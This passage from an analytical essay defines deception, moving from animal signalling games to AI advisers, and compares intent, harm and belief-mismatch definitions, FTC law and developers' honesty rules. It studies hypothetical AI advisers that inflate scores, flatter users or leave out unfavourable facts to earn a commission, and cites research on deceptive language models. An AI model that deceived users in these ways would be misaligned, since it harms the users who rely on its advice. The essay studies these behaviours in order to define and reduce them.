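Under Sobel's definition, too, the predator is not deceptive if its only alternative is to stay dark, since the prey would then think the area was empty. But Sobel's definition is stricter than Fallis and Lewis's about partial truths. If an amphibious female could have identified herself and been believed, Sobel would call her vague signal deceptive. Fallis and Lewis would not, because the signal still leaves the male better informed than before.

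Fallis and Lewis also have no agreed measure of accuracy to use, and the choice of measure here determines whether the hostile witness counts as misleading or helpful. The searcher who hears "south" gives the true direction a higher probability than before, which is an improvement on a logarithmic measure. But the searcher's error on the Brier score, summed over the four directions, rises from 0.75 to 0.89.

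### A fair compromise that counts as deceptive

Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that we shouldn't judge signals one at a time. The sender and receiver jointly build a communication channel, and a signal makes sense only as part of it. Martínez uses the same payoffs to describe a compromise between what suits females and what suits males. Calling the signals "land", "water" and "beach" after the male's response to each, the females send them in these proportions:

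| Type of female | "Land" | "Water" | "Beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Amphibious | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Aquatic | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A male who receives "beach" thinks that the female is 70% likely to be terrestrial and 30% likely to be amphibious. He can expect 7 on land, 3 in water and 8 on the beach, so the beach is his best choice. But if she is amphibious, the signal has lowered the probability he assigns to the truth from 33% to 30%, and she gets 10 instead of 2. This is deception by Skyrms's definition. Martínez finds that the signal is also misleading by the accuracy measures that Fallis and Lewis discuss.

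The average payoffs show why Martínez thinks it odd to call this manipulation:

| Arrangement | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Best for females (terrestrial and amphibious share a signal) | 10 | 8.67 |
| Martínez's compromise | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Best for males (terrestrial and amphibious send different signals) | 4.67 | 10 |

Under the compromise, each side's payoff is exactly halfway between its best and worst results in the table, though the two payoffs aren't equal. Martínez adds that if females manipulate males in the arrangement that suits females best, then males must manipulate females in the one that suits males best.

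This is a strong objection to Skyrms's definition but a weaker one to Fallis and Lewis's. Suppose half of the terrestrial females and half of the amphibious ones sent "beach", and every other female sent a signal that identified her type. The average payoffs would be exactly the same, 7.33 and 9.33. A male who received "beach" would think the two types equally likely, as in the cup game, so Fallis and Lewis wouldn't call the signal misleading, and he would learn the female's type from any other signal. With four signals instead of three, the two sides could therefore reach the same compromise without making anyone's beliefs less accurate. Martínez's signals do carry less information, 0.74 bits on average compared with 1.25 in the four-signal version, which could matter if the channel were too narrow for four signals.

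By Sobel's definitions, an amphibious female who sends "beach" in Martínez's version damages the male but doesn't deceive him. "Water" would have earned him 10 instead of 8, but it would have made him think she was probably aquatic, so neither signal leaves his beliefs closer to the truth, in Sobel's sense, than the other does.

The compromise is also hard to sustain. An amphibious female always gets 10 from "beach" and only 2 from "water", so she would do better to send "beach" every time. Martínez acknowledges that no equilibrium produces the compromise. The two sides would need a way to commit to it, and a male who had agreed to such a code in advance would have little reason to complain about any one signal. Users would have more reason to complain if an adviser adopted a similar code without telling them.

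Davis's *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* tests Martínez's view with the example of a public health agency that advises people not to buy filtered masks during a pandemic. The agency's real concern is that panic-buying would leave doctors without masks. If signals are only a means of matching actions to circumstances, the agency has done nothing dishonest. Davis accepts much of Martínez's analysis but wants to distinguish signals designed to describe the world from those designed to control what people do. One reader objected that the strategy would fail even on its own terms, because the agency would lose credibility and its next advice would have less influence.

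## How should deception by an AI system be defined?

Researchers have defined AI deception by the system's intent, by what it gains from the listener's false beliefs, by the harm it does to the listener, and by the gap between what it believes and what it says. Under the first three definitions, whether a distorted report is deceptive depends largely on who hears it, while under the fourth it doesn't depend on the listener at all.

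### Four definitions

Definitions based on intent are closest to the usual meaning of "deception". Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed one in 2023, which *The Secret Agenda* (2025) summarises as "intentionally communicating a false belief that is not believed to be true". *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts the idea to language models. To count as deceptive, the model must deliberately try to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that it considers false.

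Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, leave intention out. They call a signal deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The user's action brings the system an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to what the user believes.
3. The user's belief is out of line with the system's own belief.

The third condition compares the user's belief with the system's, not with the truth. If an adviser wrongly thinks a good plan is bad and recommends it anyway to earn a commission, the user ends up correctly believing the plan is good, but the adviser has still deceived them.

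Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by the listener's *regret*:

regret = expected reward from acting on prior beliefs − expected reward after listening.

The speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. The definition has two versions because "reward" can mean either how well things turn out for the listener or how accurate the listener's beliefs are.

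The fourth kind of definition compares a model's words with its beliefs. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) defines deceit as output that misrepresents what the system knows, produced with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. Without the intent requirement, this becomes a pure mismatch definition, under which a system deceives whenever it says something it believes to be false.

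### Six cases

Suppose a business plan is a good investment only if it is worth at least 6 out of 10. The adviser knows this plan is worth 5 but earns a commission if the user invests. The user will invest only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the plan is good, and without advice they aren't that sure. The adviser knows whether the user is literal or informed.

The adviser might add 2 and give the plan a 7, say the opposite of the truth, praise the plan as it praises every plan, or mention only the plan's real strengths. In the final case, the user is already 80% sure that the plan is good, and the adviser agrees. Where a cell has two verdicts, the first is for a literal user and the second for an informed one:

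| Is it deceptive? | Intent | Gain from false belief | Harm to the listener | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2, informed user | No | No | No | Yes |
| Adds 2, literal user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always says the opposite | Yes / No | Yes / No | Yes / No | Yes / Yes |
| Praises every plan | Disputed / No | Yes / No | Yes / No | Yes / Yes |
| Tells only favourable truths | Yes / No | Yes / No | Outcome only / No | No / No |
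| Agrees with the user | Disputed / No | Yes / Disputed | Beliefs only / No | Yes / Yes |

Changing the listener changes every verdict in the first three columns and none in the last.

An informed user who hears a 7 subtracts 2 and doesn't invest, so the report neither benefits the adviser nor harms the user. If the adviser expects the subtraction, it can't be trying to create a false belief. Only the mismatch definition counts this report as deceptive. The same is true of the adviser who always says the opposite of what it believes. The Bullshit Index also compares claims with beliefs, but it gives that adviser the same score as an honest one.

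Constant praise is hard to classify under the intent definition. An adviser that praises a plan it knows is bad wants the user to think well of the plan, which seems like an attempt to create a false belief. But it would have said the same about a good plan, so the falsity of the belief plays no part in its aim. Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from bullshit by whether the system has learned to benefit from false beliefs or benefits from them only by coincidence. Two models could therefore give the same compliment, and only one of them count as deceptive, because their developers trained them differently.

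The two versions of the harm definition can give different verdicts when an adviser tells only part of the truth. Suppose a plan will succeed if and only if it has enough customers and manageable debts. The user thinks each is 75% likely, independently of the other, so they think success is about 56% likely. The adviser truthfully reports that there are enough customers but doesn't mention the debts, which are unmanageable. A literal user is now 75% sure of success, invests and loses money. Yet their beliefs about the two facts have become more accurate on average, because they are now right about the customers and no more wrong about the debts. Their belief about the plan's success has become less accurate, so the verdict depends on which beliefs one measures.

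Agreement does the reverse. If the adviser's support raises a literal user's confidence from 80% to 95%, their beliefs get worse, but they would have invested anyway. An informed user who ignores the adviser also invests. All three of Chen and colleagues' conditions then hold, even though the adviser's words did not change the decision. Elsewhere the survey requires the signal to induce the false belief, so the adviser would not count as deceptive. The intent definition does cover "maintaining" a false belief, but an adviser who agrees only to please the user may not be aiming to maintain one.

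Measuring deception by regret can also classify an honest adviser as deceptive. In the earlier example, a plan makes a profit if at least one of two customers signs. A user who would have invested decides not to after the adviser truthfully reports that the first customer has declined. If the second customer then signs, the user has missed a profit by listening, so the regret is positive. Averaging over many plans removes this problem for informed users, because honest information can't make them worse off on average.

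### Finding out what a model intends or believes

The intent and mismatch definitions are hard to apply because an output alone doesn't reveal what produced it. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses two coins. The first decides whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the second decides whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program says it will make the trade but not admit it, even though nothing in the program favours concealment.

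Comparing two kinds of false report gives better evidence. A model that made the trade protects its gains by denying it, while one that didn't make the trade gains nothing by confessing to it. If the model tends to give only the false report that benefits it, the advantage of misleading someone probably contributes to this pattern. If it tends to give both, it may just be inaccurate.

Shkolnikov tested two families of open-weight models and found that behaviour which looked deceptive could arise without a deceptive mechanism. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model preferred a deceptive answer. Even then, the model's strategy might have come from the prompt or the training data, as when a person reads out a misleading script. That would matter for tracing the deception to its source, but it would not make the listener any less misled.

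Applying the mismatch definition requires knowing what the model believes, though not whether it intends to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that beliefs can be much harder to establish for a language model than for a person or an animal, partly because a model may be playing a role. The paper treats beliefs as whatever best explains behaviour. On that view, if a model scores a plan at 7 but consistently turns it down when investing a budget of its own, we have some reason to say it believes the plan is worth less than 7.

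Harm to the listener is easier to measure. Abdulhai and colleagues had 50 people rate how deceptive a speaker was in three kinds of simulated conversation. The table gives the correlation between those ratings and each measure:

| Conversation | Worse outcome | Less accurate beliefs | Both, weighted to fit the ratings | GPT-4's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
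| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

People's ratings thus followed the listener's beliefs more closely than the outcome. In a later study, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how much further the listener's beliefs were from the truth after a conversation than before it. Across 60 conversations, this measure correlated at 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

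The later measure adds up errors across facts, so a truth can cancel out a lie. If a listener starts at 50% on two claims and becomes 90% sure of both, one true and one false, the total error doesn't change. The listener in these conversations was also a language model, and it wasn't told to suspect deception. The study therefore supports judging deception by its effect on a trusting listener, but it doesn't show how people judge an exaggeration that the listener sees through.

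### The reasonable consumer

Consumer law also has to decide which listener counts. The FTC (1983), the US Federal Trade Commission, set out its approach in a policy statement on deception. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
- The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The claim, omission or practice is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does.

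None of the three mentions intent, and nobody has to show that a consumer was actually deceived. The FTC looks at the overall impression rather than at each sentence, so true statements can be deceptive if they leave out something important. An accurate disclosure in small print may not correct a misleading headline.

The FTC does not assume that a reasonable consumer is fully informed or takes every claim literally. It quotes an earlier decision saying that a seller may call pastry "Danish" even if a few people think it comes from Denmark. But an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough, though the FTC's statement gives no percentage.

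The FTC generally doesn't pursue *puffery*, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. It rejected a puffery defence from a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase added credibility to other grossly exaggerated claims.

The FTC uses "puffery" to mean an expression of opinion rather than a statement of fact, whereas some economists use it for an exaggeration that the audience decodes. "A wonderful plan" fits the FTC's definition better than "7 out of 10", so the puffery defence is more natural for praise that carries no information than for an inflated score that an informed user can decode. An AI adviser might not be able to use the defence for either, because the FTC generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact, and users may reasonably take a model's assessment as expert.

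Requiring that a significant minority be misled could also excuse an adviser when few users are literal, which is when each literal user loses most. In the earlier model of exaggeration with literal users, the adviser exaggerates more when fewer users are literal.

### One model for experts and novices

When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. It judges a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know, and a promise of a cure aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on them. This test works for an AI system sold only to doctors, but a general chatbot may give the same answer to a doctor and a frightened patient.

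Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users are experts who always subtract 2 from its scores, and the other 20% are novices who take them literally. For a plan worth 5, the chatbot could do one of three things:

| What the chatbot does | Experts' estimate | Novices' estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a 7 | 5 | 7 | 0.8 |
| Gives a 5 without warning | 3 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Gives a 5 and tells everyone it no longer adds 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

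The inflated score is harmless if the test is the typical user, but it is probably deceptive under the FTC's standard, since a fifth of users seems a significant minority. Correcting the score without telling anyone would mislead the experts instead, at least until they noticed.

A chatbot can serve both experts and novices by giving an accurate score and clearly announcing the change. It could instead guess who it is talking to and give experts a 7 and novices a 5, but it would sometimes guess wrong, and users who compared notes would find that the same plan had two scores. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough, because it doesn't tell novices which way the scores are wrong or by how much.

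It therefore makes sense to treat the reasonable user of a general-purpose model as a novice with ordinary knowledge. Novices may be unable to correct inflated answers, and experts lose nothing from accurate answers once they know the answers are accurate.

### What developers require

In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company says that it wants its model Claude to be "exceptionally helpful" as well as honest. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists the forms of honesty it includes. Taken in their ordinary senses, four of them cover different distortions:

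| Requirement | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Adding 2, saying the opposite, praising a plan it thinks is bad, agreeing with a user it thinks is wrong | Selective truth |
| Calibrated | Stating 90% confidence when 70% of answers are right | Stating the same 70% for every answer |
| Forthright | Withholding facts that the user would want | Exaggerating facts that it does share |
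| Non-deceptive | Misleading a user with true statements | Exaggeration that the user decodes |

The list also includes being transparent and non-manipulative. No single requirement covers all six cases in the earlier table, but together they do. The demand for helpfulness also counts against giving every answer the same confidence, even if that confidence is well calibrated.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces an October 2026 revision of the company's rules, organised around five values that include honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That description covers false scores, false agreement and overconfidence, but by itself it doesn't clearly cover an adviser who truthfully praises a plan's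 customers and leaves out its debts. Another of the five values, human agency, counts against that omission because it calls for strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

Rules this general leave much to interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An expert known to subtract 2 from every score would be a harder example.

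### Literal accuracy or accurate beliefs?

A developer could require a model to make only accurate statements, or to leave users with accurate beliefs. The case for requiring accurate statements is largely practical. An auditor can compare the model's score for a plan with the plan's true quality without knowing who read the score, and the model doesn't have to guess how a user will interpret it. The rule also protects users who take scores at face value and so can't correct for bias themselves.

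Its main weakness is that a model can obey it and still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Enforcing it may even encourage this selective truth-telling, as disclosure rules seem to have done with the Grok model in the persuasion game described earlier.

A rule about beliefs covers selective truth-telling, because it depends on what the user will believe after hearing the answer. Developers can also train models to follow such a rule. Abdulhai and colleagues used belief error as a penalty and cut a small Llama model's average score for misleading a house buyer from 0.42 to 0.11. Its score for getting the buyer to come to a viewing also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40, possibly because some of its earlier success came from misleading the buyer.

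But a rule that a model must leave users with accurate beliefs can require it to make a false statement. If an expert will subtract 2 from any score the model gives, the model must give a plan a 7 to make them believe it is worth 5. Abdulhai and colleagues note more generally that a false statement can bring a listener closer to the truth. A model that followed this rule would have to keep inflating its scores for as long as users expected inflation, and would mislead anyone whose expectations it misjudged.

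The two rules work better together. A model should say only what it believes to be true, and should choose and arrange its true statements so that an ordinary user who takes them at face value gets an accurate picture. The first rule excludes the 7, and the second excludes leaving out the debts. Auditors can test the second by showing the model's answers to people or simulated users who don't know its habits.

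The definition of deception depends largely on what counts as an accurate belief. *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) studies an adviser who bears a cost only for lies that are believed. Telling someone at midday that it is midnight costs nothing, because nobody believes it. The cost depends on how far the user's belief is from the one they would have held if the adviser had followed its usual reporting rule. Kartik's lying costs depend instead on the literal words, while Sobel's definition of deception compares beliefs with the truth.

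In their example, one plan in three is good, to put it in terms of investments. The user wants to invest only in good plans and invests when at least 50% sure, while the adviser wants an investment every time. The last column follows from their figures:

| Cost of deceiving the user | Adviser's best reporting rule | Plans that get an investment | User's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing it says is credible | None | 1 in 3 |
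| Equal to the change in belief | Approves only good plans | 1 in 3 | None |
| Prohibitive | Approves good plans and half of the bad ones | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

With the middle cost, the adviser has no reason to lie. Approving a bad plan would gain it one investment, but it would also raise the user's belief from 0 to 1, at a cost equal to that gain. A prohibitive cost commits the adviser to its rule, so it can do what the prosecutor did in the earlier example. The user knows that half of the plans it approves are bad, so no approval counts as deceptive.

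In the Crawford and Sobel setting, by contrast, Eilat and Neeman find that raising the cost of deception works like reducing the adviser's bias, which makes its messages more informative. But in the investment example, the user makes as many mistakes with an adviser that never breaks its word as with no adviser. A rule against departing from users' expectations is therefore not enough if the adviser can choose those expectations.
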